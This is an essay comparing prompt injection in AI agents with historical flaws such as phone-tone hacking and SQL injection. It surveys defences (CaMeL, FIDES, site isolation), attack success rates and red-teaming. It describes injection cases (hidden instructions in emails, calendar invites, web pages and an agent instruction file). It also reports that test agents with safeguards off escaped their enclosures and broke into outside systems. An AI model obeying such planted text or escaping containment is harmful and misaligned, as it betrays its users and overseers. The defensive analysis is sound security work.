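| 693 million hours | 69 years | 50% | 2,000 hours |
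| 2.3 billion hours | 230 years | 90% | 10,000 hours |

Anderson calculates that ten years of work by a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources makes the attacker's job about 10 percent harder. He adds that perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. In that case the attacker needs 100 times as many hours, which could mean finding 100 volunteers, but the defender still finds the same small share of the bugs.

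If half of the bugs were buffer overflows, a compiler that eliminated them would remove as many bugs at once as 69 years of testing. Frameworks that write safe database queries had a similar effect on SQL injection as they spread.

The example unrealistically assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, and it describes a product with an enormous number of bugs. OpenBSD's developers had already searched their code before the study began, and they appear to have removed two-thirds of the known and unknown flaws in less than eight years. Ageing can therefore help a small, careful project within a few years, but a large, careless product may go out of use before it benefits.

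### The flood of 2026

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws were probably there already, and AI tools made them easier to find. As with OpenSSL after 2014, the increase doesn't mean that software suddenly became worse.

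The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, but the total number of recorded flaws has doubled. The number of exploited flaws has therefore also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 by mid-November. It may still rise, since attackers often begin to use a flaw long after its publication.

In Anderson's example, AI has the same effect as more hours of testing by both sides. Suppose the attacker and the defender each test for 100 times as many hours. In the first year the defender finds 63 percent of the bugs, but the attacker finds about 63 bugs instead of one. After five years the defender has found more than 99 percent, and the attacker is finding less than one new bug a year. On these assumptions, faster testing makes the first few years much more dangerous and later years safer than they would be without it.

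The calculation depends on the defender repairing each bug at once. By autumn 2026, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were recent. Anderson expected something like this in 2001, when he joked that the defender in his example would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would filter out his messages.

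## Are the weaknesses of AI systems like those of earlier platforms?

In the 1960s, a caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. The hacker John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. The trick worked because the telephone network sent commands as tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices, and its equipment couldn't tell whether a tone came from the network or a caller.

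In 2024 Bruce Schneier used this story to explain prompt injection, in Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but people also learned to imitate the tones for inserted coins and for repair equipment. The weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, put the network's commands on a separate channel, and whistling into a phone no longer did anything. (The new system trusted every phone company connected to it, and criminals who got access to the command channel later used it to intercept text messages. But it did stop ordinary callers.)

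Anyone who cites earlier platforms in a debate about AI has to show that the weaknesses are alike. If prompt injection resembles the flaw that let callers control the telephone network with tones, some redesign should end it, and customers can fairly ask when to expect one. If no redesign can end it, the history of SQL injection, which had a good remedy from the start, is a poor guide to what AI companies can do.

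### No separate channel inside a language model

David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. A parameterised query makes a database determine what the command is before it processes a visitor's text. A language model has no such step. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. When a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the request and the CV become one sequence, so a line hidden in the CV affects the next token through the same calculation as the recruiter's request.

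Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them, which makes attacks harder. But the markers are tokens too, and the model follows them only because of its training, so wording that the training didn't cover may still get through. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can always rephrase an instruction. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way developers can prevent SQL injection.

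This argument is strong for current models but weaker for future ones. Computer memory doesn't distinguish instructions from data either, since it stores both as numbers, but PC processors eventually gained the kind of hardware mark that Multics had used to keep them apart. Someone may find an equivalent for language models, and Schneier expects that someone will. Labelling each token with its source would be easy, but nobody knows how to guarantee that the label controls the model's calculation.

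The hardware mark that stops a processor from running data as code did not fully fix buffer overflows. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and the security firm Gray Swan, attackers got around it by chaining together code already in the program. Parameterised queries are an unusually complete fix for SQL injection, so prompt injection looks more exceptional next to SQL injection than next to buffer overflows.

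A second difference, which may matter more, is that people want AI agents to obey some of what they read, whereas a database never has a good reason to treat a customer's name as a command. An agent using an unfamiliar booking site, for example, must follow the site's directions. Schneier makes the same point about language models in general, saying they are useful because data influences their behaviour. Even with perfect labels, somebody would have to decide which instructions in a web page the agent should follow. A page can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, by stating a false price or the wrong account number.

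### The confusable deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with many permissions that can be made to act for someone with few. One example is the Cold Fusion sample page of the 1990s, which fetched a server's private administration pages for any visitor. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check what the person behind each request is allowed to do.

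An email assistant is in a similar position, because it has its owner's permissions and reads text written by strangers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", since no check inside the model can reliably establish whose request it is carrying out. The developer can still limit the damage from outside the model. David C likes a rule, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who sends an email can't open the recipient's files, so an assistant reading that email shouldn't be able to either.

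The rule works even when the stranger fools the model, because ordinary software sets the permissions. But it also prevents many of the tasks people want an assistant for, such as answering a customer's email with information from the company's files.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Operating systems handle programs that may be hostile by controlling what those programs can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model inside an agent the same way. The model proposes an action, and software outside the model checks it against a policy and allows or blocks it. The paper calls this software a reference monitor, the Anderson panel's term from 1972, and sets nearly the same conditions for it as the panel did.

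The paper's evidence is eleven real attacks on AI products. In one, text planted in a web page or document got into the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. In another, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it exempted one by mistake, and a planted instruction could use it to leak secret keys. The phf script of 1996 had a similar gap.

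All eleven attacks broke the rule that sensitive information should not flow to untrusted places, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. This supports the claim that old security principles apply to new products. It is weaker evidence that following those principles would have stopped the attacks, because the researchers worked backwards from known cases and did not rebuild the products to test this.

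*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. For example, a recruiter's CV tool could send each CV to a separate copy of the model and accept only a number back. A candidate who hid an instruction in their CV might still raise their own score, but could not lower anyone else's or make the tool send an email.

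### How CaMeL handles an email task

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same idea to agents with many tools. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a written plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

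1. The first model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program before anybody's data arrives.

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message  = format_text(schedule)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", message)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the calendar entries under the name `schedule`. The first model never sees them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the entries to the second model, which tidies them into a message. This model has no tools and can only return text.
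4. Before the third line, the interpreter can check a rule about where calendar data may go. It then sends the message.

Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction to forward private emails to another address. The second model reads the invitation and may well try to follow the instruction, but it can't send anything. The first model, which wrote the plan, never reads the invitation. The plan contains one email to one recipient, and the stranger can't add a step or change the address.

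A parameterised query fixes the database command first and treats everything that arrives later as a value, and CaMeL in effect does the same for an agent's plan. But the second model still mixes instructions with data, so the stranger can change the wording of the message that John Doe receives. The protection also works only if the plan never needs revising. If the user asks the assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list, the assistant has to read the list to know the steps.

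*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. If the planning model has read an untrusted email, FIDES blocks it from taking consequential actions, such as sending a message to an outside address. To keep the planning model free to act, FIDES can hide the email from it and have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the email in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email can still make the answer wrong, but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the planning model.

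### What containment costs

Designs like these stop attacks partly by limiting what agents can do, which leaves some tasks unfinished. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking jobs. None of the 882 attack cases succeeded against CaMeL in any of four versions. The table shows how many of the 92 ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack.

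| Model | Without protection | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 tasks (57.6%) | 35 tasks (38.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 tasks (59.8%) | 34 tasks (37.0%) |

CaMeL therefore reduced the completed work by about a third and used roughly five times as much computation. He and his colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in CaMeL, though they say they used its recommended settings. Some of their other results are more favourable to CaMeL. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed about 42.5 percent of its tasks with CaMeL and 42.7 percent without protection, so nearly all of the loss affects users who are not under attack. With PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, the Gemini agent completed fewer ordinary tasks than with CaMeL, and the Llama agent completed the same number. PIGuard also let a few attacks through.

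A looser design, IPIGuard, lets the agent use any tool that only reads data. With Gemini it completed 73.9 percent of ordinary tasks, more than the unprotected agent, apparently because planning in advance stopped the model from pausing to ask the user for the time. But an average of 3.4 percent of attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with its rules on, stopped every attack in the same benchmark and completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent whose rules were also enforced. With the rules off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

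Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to contain, because a planner that can't see the screen has to guess what will be on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out many possibilities in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected agents.

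An agent that follows a fixed plan can still be vulnerable to branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can fake something on the screen that sends the agent down a branch already in it. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Comparing several views of the screen makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

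*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences, 33 of which need extra computation. Like the other papers, it concludes that strictly limiting what an agent may trust prevents prompt injection but also restricts what the agent can do.

### How far the operating-system comparison goes

The difficult part of securing an agent is writing the rules. An Android app mostly does one job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with each request, and the request is in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably translate "do not share sensitive data" into rules that software can enforce, because the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the situation. If a second language model writes the rules, security again depends on a model that an attacker might fool.

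Labels have a similar problem. When a model reads a secret file and a public web page together, a cautious system has to assume that everything the model writes afterwards contains information from both. Soon all the data carries every label, so the labels are useless for deciding what the agent may send.

*AgentKernel* (2026) takes the comparison literally and proposes an "agentic operating system". Its guarantees assume that every route from the agent to a model, a tool or stored memory passes through the system's checkpoints, so they fail if somebody leaves the agent a password that lets it bypass them. They also don't cover poor decisions that break no rule, which the paper treats as a reliability problem. Android had the same gap when weather apps sent users' locations to advertisers with permissions that the users had granted.

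A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way out of its enclosure. During tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents in separate enclosures used a shared software-download service to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the enclosures broke the old rules, because the download service could make requests that nobody checked. That diagnosis is fair, but experienced engineers built those enclosures, and the Anderson panel's testers also kept finding another unchecked route.

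### Seven browsers with agents

AI companies now build agents into web browsers, which rely on a protection from 1996 called the same-origin policy. The policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it was never meant to restrict the user, who can read her balance on her bank's page and type it into any other site. An agent that acts with the user's powers can do this too, and instructions on a website may be able to make it do so.

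In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built harmless test pages on two domains and embedded a page from one in a page from the other, as many sites do with advertisements. They then manually gave each browser's agent the same kinds of requests to check whether it could read the embedded page, read other tabs, type into forms and remember what it had seen on other sites.

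| Browser | Reads an embedded page from another site | Types into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, but not passwords |
| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

An agent that can read one site and act on another can carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated stealing data this way only on Atlas. The conditions for it also existed in the other three browsers in the top half of the table, but their agents refused the simple instructions the researchers planted. Claude for Chrome worried them most, because it could also run scripts inside other sites' pages.

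OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. The objection has some merit, since in their basic test the user asked the agent to do what the page said, which is very different from tricking it. But their claim is conditional on an injection succeeding. In these browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection, whereas in an ordinary browser it holds regardless of the text on a page.

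Some risks do not require injection. Three of the agents used what they had read on earlier sites when they answered questions about later ones. An agent that read a false telephone number on a fake bank page could therefore give it to a user who asks for the bank's number weeks later.

Brave, Edge and Firefox show that a maker can keep sites apart if it accepts a less useful agent. Firefox's agent, for instance, received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the situation a significant step back for browser security. They want browser makers to give each site its own agent, keep track of where information came from, and reserve sensitive actions for the user. In their paper, they advised people to avoid these browsers, but on their website, which they updated in April 2026, they recommend caution. The tests covered one moment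 in a fast-changing market, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined to do it.

Netscape left windows unprotected in 1995, when hardly anyone had thought about scripts reading other pages. The makers of AI browsers had nearly 30 years of experience with the same-origin policy, which restricts such reading, but four of the seven products let an agent work around it.

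### How often attacks succeed

For most old vulnerabilities, an attack either works on a given version or doesn't. Prompt injection works only some of the time, and its measured success rate depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported the figures in Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August. *AutoDojo* (2026), an outside benchmark, generates new attacks for each defence.

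| Model | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding work, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack in the user's own message, from OpenAI's automated attacker | about 0.05% |
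| GPT-5.6, three versions | Attack hidden in material that the agent reads | 2.94–3.77% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | *AutoDojo*'s attacks, with a filter on | 8.2% |

Each test used different attacks and tasks, so the rows aren't a ranking of companies. The two Anthropic settings are the most useful comparison because they use the same model, which resisted every attempt when its work was narrow but failed often when it operated a whole screen.

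Persistence also matters. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6 percent after 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent, and in some test situations the attack apparently failed however often it was tried. This is better than independent attempts would predict, but it is still a poor result for somebody who leaves an agent running on a computer all day.

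Attack success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. In OpenAI's tests on an older model, GPT-5.1, the company's automated attacker succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human testers in 13 percent. He et al. similarly found that several defences that did well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5 and 82 percent of the time once the attack adapted to them, while their own design failed 6.6 percent of the time on Gemini. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is strong or that the test was easy.

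Vague requests also help attackers. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when users left the most to the agent and 13.9 percent when they specified the task fully. As with CaMeL, protection made the agent less useful. The filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro stopped all the fixed attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

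Models are improving, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes injection as a solved problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reach, repair and timing

An SQL injection attack usually has to fit one site's forms and database, although a flaw in a shared product such as MOVEit can expose thousands of organisations. An instruction hidden in an email may work against many users of the same model. If 3 percent of attempts succeeded outside the laboratory, an attacker who emailed 10,000 users would hijack the agents of about 300. The harm would then depend on the tools each agent has. A hijacked chatbot with no tools can only write misleading text, but an agent in a browser can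 reach every site where its user is logged in.

AI companies can repair their products much faster than phone makers could, because a fix on their own servers, like Microsoft's for Copilot, reaches every customer at once. But retraining a model against one family of attacks only lowers those attacks' success rate. The fast repairs that eliminate a vulnerability are mostly changes to the software around the model, such as removing a permission.

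The makers of AI systems also had early warning. People were describing prompt injection by September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and CaMeL appeared in March 2025, some months before the Comet and Atlas browsers. These designs could have let the makers build a narrower agent with firm limits, though not a general-purpose agent that was both safe and fully useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one with current models.

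| | Earlier platforms | AI systems | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software ran outsiders' data as instructions | Models follow outsiders' text as instructions, and sometimes should | Mostly |
| Full fix | Parameterised queries for SQL injection, separate signalling for phone tones | None known; outside limits contain some of the damage | No |
| Reach of one attack | One site or one product, except for worms | Everything the agent can reach, and possibly other users of the same model | Partly |
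| Speed of patching | Days to years, depending on owners, developers and phone makers | Often immediate for hosted products, but a retrained model may still fail | Faster, less complete |
| Secure designs known at launch | Usually, as with Multics before Windows 95 | For narrow agents, yes; for general-purpose agents, no | Partly |

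## Does history support tolerating weaknesses in AI systems?

AI companies sell general-purpose agents even though nobody knows how to make one resist prompt injection reliably. They could have waited, or sold only narrow agents with firm limits. The case for selling the riskier agents today rests largely on history, since people gained a great deal from the web and the PC while both were full of flaws.

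### Society coped before

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and cryptographer at the University of Minnesota, gave the broadest version of this defence. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010), he pointed out that experts had been raising the same alarms for 30 years and that none of the giant disasters they warned of had happened. He added that the world economy had done very well over the previous decade, even counting the crash of 2008, which hackers did not cause.

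He concluded that people can't build secure systems and wouldn't accept them if they could, because they want more flexibility than strict rules allow. Security is only a means to other goals. A society that lives with car accidents and hurricanes can live with some hacking, as long as it stays below a certain level.

Odlyzko thought that ordinary life had kept it below that level, and his best example is the fax. In the 1980s, businesses accepted easily forged faxed signatures while specialists worked on unforgeable digital ones. A forged fax seldom did serious harm because a deal also involved phone calls, meetings and bank transfers. Someone who forged an order for 500 chairs would have trouble when the supplier rang to arrange delivery. Criminals also need helpers, for example to launder money, and helpers make mistakes.

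Odlyzko went further in a 2019 essay, "Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important", which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) excerpts. He wrote that the accountants who had refused to spend more on security were right. He asked whether any cyberattack had hurt a large population nearly as much as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. He conceded that a "digital Pearl Harbor" would almost surely come, and argued that society could change only how often such events happen and how bad they are. In the introduction, which barnoldlaw (2019) reproduces, he claimed only that muddling through was good enough, not that it was the best possible approach.

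In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko responded to several objections. Asked about a devastating attack by a foreign power, he said that only states, and possibly terrorist and criminal organisations, could launch one, so governments should deal with that threat, while businesses should guard against everyday crime and keep good backups. He agreed that attackers exploit badly organised "spaghetti" code, but said that it also trips them up, so they seldom get in without leaving traces.

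One of his answers weakens his case. He said that standard precautions experts had recommended for decades would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and he took companies' failure to adopt them as a sign that the risk had not mattered much. But he added that the companies that lost large databases of personal information now see that they were wrong. Much of the harm from those losses also fell on the people in the databases. As Anderson's work on cash machines showed, a company's decision not to spend money on security reflects its own potential losses from a theft, which may be far smaller than everyone else's.

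In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) accepted that the world had coped so far. He worried that this would change as computers gained autonomy and physical abilities, which would make security "a matter of life and death".

AI agents remove some of the protection that Odlyzko describes. The supplier who rings about the chairs may become suspicious, but if one agent places the order and another accepts it and arranges payment, nobody makes that call. Odlyzko thought computers were dangerous mainly because they make actions cheap, fast and far-reaching, and that the remedy was to slow things down. His slides, *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, call such delays "speed bumps" and give the example of electronic voting machines that also print a paper record. By his reasoning, society can tolerate an easily fooled agent if a person still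 approves its payments, but there is much less support for tolerating one that can send money on its own.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Odlyzko's view recently faced a severe test. Researchers had found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server running PHP, the programming language used by around 70 percent of websites. Details leaked early, so the PHP project rushed out a fix on 21 October 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that attackers were already using the flaws. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took websites offline as a precaution.

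About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Odlyzko could fairly count this as another disaster that didn't happen. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the flaws were also harder to exploit than they first seemed, because an attacker needed to know the server's exact PHP version and build.

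But society coped by responding to the flaws. Administrators worked through the night or shut down their sites, and the content delivery company Cloudflare blocked attack traffic for its customers. There may also have been more cases than those confirmed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes later attacks that used the same flaws to install backdoors and destructive tools.

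### Some harms never go away

OpenAI compares prompt injection with fraud. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". People still use email and shop online despite scams, because banks, police and email providers keep the losses tolerable. OpenAI hopes to do the same for agents by finding attacks before criminals do. Its rapid-response method works like this:

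1. OpenAI trains a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeds.
2. The attacking model drafts an injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns a full record of what the agent thought and did. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so this gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times over.
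4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.
5. OpenAI sends the new version to every user.

In one test, the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. After the update, the agent detected the instructions and asked the user what to do.

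Google takes a similar view. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google generates variants of each new attack, retrains its models on them, and uses simple rules to block urgent threats while the models are being retrained.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses, and people can learn to spot them. Prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the product, so OpenAI has to fix it. The Decoder thinks the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

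The contrast between people and products is overstated. Odlyzko argues in his slides that teaching people about security won't solve the problem, and OpenAI's method is also a way of teaching the model. The point about responsibility is stronger, because nobody designed or sells human gullibility, but OpenAI built the agent, decides what it can do and earns money from it. The company also leaves some of the work to users. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI advises them to limit the agent's access, check its requests for confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions. Android users rarely read permission requests, so many people will probably ignore this advice too.

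OpenAI made a stronger version of the argument three months later, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A company that lets its customer service staff give refunds knows that some customers will lie. It trains the staff, but it also sets a maximum refund in the software to limit the loss from a successful lie. OpenAI thinks agents need similar limits because filters usually miss the better attacks. In one attack from 2025, an email that looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring said the assistant was authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

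ChatGPT now checks whether a link would send out information from the conversation, and if so, asks the user or blocks the link. In this version of the argument, developers accept that attackers will fool the agent and try to limit the damage, an approach that Odlyzko's examples support.

The comparison with staff still leaves out that copies of a model share the same weaknesses. One email can fool many of them, whereas a lie that fools one employee may not fool the next.

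It is also uncertain how well the rapid-response method works. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the December update. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers set two automated attackers on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tried new attacks on both copies.

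The copy trained on more attacks did worse. At its worst, it was successfully attacked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The test was small, and the researchers had picked tasks that were easy to attack, but they saw the same pattern in three of four setups. They think the attacker that produced more attacks had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist little beyond those.

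When the researchers rewarded the attacker for finding new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks almost never worked. Attackers given about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the difficult tasks. The method can work, but the number of attacks a maker has found is weak evidence of how safe its agent is.

### Attackers are slow to arrive

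*We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay on the AI blog Second Thoughts, suggests that makers of AI agents may have some time before attacks become serious. Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, but viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. When the essay was published, agents were new and had few users, so there was little money in attacking them. Apart from researchers' tests, it reports no real attacks except some clumsy hidden text in academic papers that asked AI reviewers for praise. O'Donnell's model of Mac malware similarly predicts that attackers will ignore a platform until it is big enough to be worth the effort.

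If the quiet period is long, a maker can release a weak product, learn from it and repair it before many people get hurt. But the essay is more a warning than a defence. Its writer expects the quiet period to end sooner this time because things move much faster than in the 1970s. Microsoft could also move its customers to a kind of secure operating system that engineers already knew how to build, but nobody has a secure design for general-purpose agents.

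The PC's quiet period also did too little good to support the argument. By the writer's own dates, viruses were a serious problem by the early 1990s, yet Microsoft released Windows 95 without protecting users' files from the programs they ran. Antivirus companies then struggled to keep up. For example, when they began checking whether program files had grown, the Chernobyl virus hid in unused gaps inside the files so that their length stayed the same.

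Evidence from 2026 suggests that the period of few serious attacks on AI agents is ending. Google searched a large archive of public web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts to steal data looked like experiments. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, so the search may have missed other cases.

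*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that the firm Forever Security found in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file had the name that coding agents look for when checking for instructions, and it contained commands to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever stopped the attack before it did any real damage, then reproduced it with two leading coding agents.

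None of these reports describes large losses, so attackers have still done less than many people feared. But criminals were making real attempts about a year after AI browsers reached the public. Security firms have a commercial reason to publicise such cases.

### Learning through use

Some defences appear only after people have used a product. Netscape, for example, wrote the same-origin policy after outsiders had shown what scripts could do. OpenAI appeals to this kind of history when it describes testing real systems, reacting to failures and fixing them as a "well-worn path" to better protection. A company that kept its agents in the laboratory until they were safe might never learn how criminals would attack them.

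OpenAI's own method partly answers this argument. The company says its automated attacker finds new strategies before they appear in the wild, and Google invites outside researchers to attack unreleased features. Both companies can therefore learn a lot without exposing the public. Wide release also shows which attacks criminals prefer and how careless ordinary users are, but a company could learn much of that by giving limited agents to a smaller group of volunteers.

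More experience may not fix the cause either. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic". He doubted the trade-off made sense for everyday users until agents had clearer limits.

People also have to act on what they learn. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found the underlying bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody could exploit the bugs then, so they stayed in the software until another team, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. PHP's foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain a language that runs most of the web. OpenAI and Google have far more money, so they have less excuse for not fixing a known weakness.

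### When tolerance pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent saves each user $300 worth of time a year. In any year, 2 percent of users have an ordinary incident, such as a hijacked agent buying something, and lose $2,000 on average. The expected loss is $40 per user, so the average user comes out $260 ahead. With a million users, about 20,000 have an incident each year and lose $40 million in total. The maker can plan for this and could refund them by adding $40 to the yearly price.

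Now add a rare failure that hits every user at once. An attacker finds a message that works on every copy of the agent and sends it to all million users over a weekend. Each loses $10,000, more than in an ordinary incident because the banks can't stop a million payments in time. The total is $10 billion, which the maker probably can't refund. A user's average yearly gain is now:

```
gain = B − p × c − q × C
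```

Here B is the yearly benefit, p and c are the chance and cost of an ordinary incident, and q and C are the yearly chance of the shared failure and its cost to each user. The gain falls to zero when q is $260 / $10,000, or 2.6 percent.

Suppose the maker also offers a limited agent that asks a person before it pays anyone. It is slower and saves only $250 a year, but a shared failure costs each user $1,000 instead of $10,000. For simplicity, ordinary incidents cost the same as before.

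| Yearly chance of a shared failure | Average gain, full agent | Average gain, limited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (once in 1,000 years) | $250 | $209 |
| 1% (once in 100 years) | $160 | $200 |
| 2.6% (about once in 38 years) | $0 | $184 |
| 5% (once in 20 years) | −$240 | $160 |

If shared failures are very rare, the full agent is the better choice and its weakness is worth tolerating. If the yearly chance of a shared failure is above about 0.6 percent, the limited agent is better, although both are still worth having. Above 2.6 percent, people would be better off without the full agent.

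Experience is a poor guide to which row of the table is correct. At a 5 percent yearly chance, the full agent is a bad bargain, but there is a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without a shared failure. During those years every user would seem to gain $260, and warnings against the agent would seem mistaken. The decades without a disaster that Odlyzko points to are good evidence that such disasters are uncommon, but they can't show that the chance is small enough to accept when the possible loss is very large, especially for a new product that fails in new ways.

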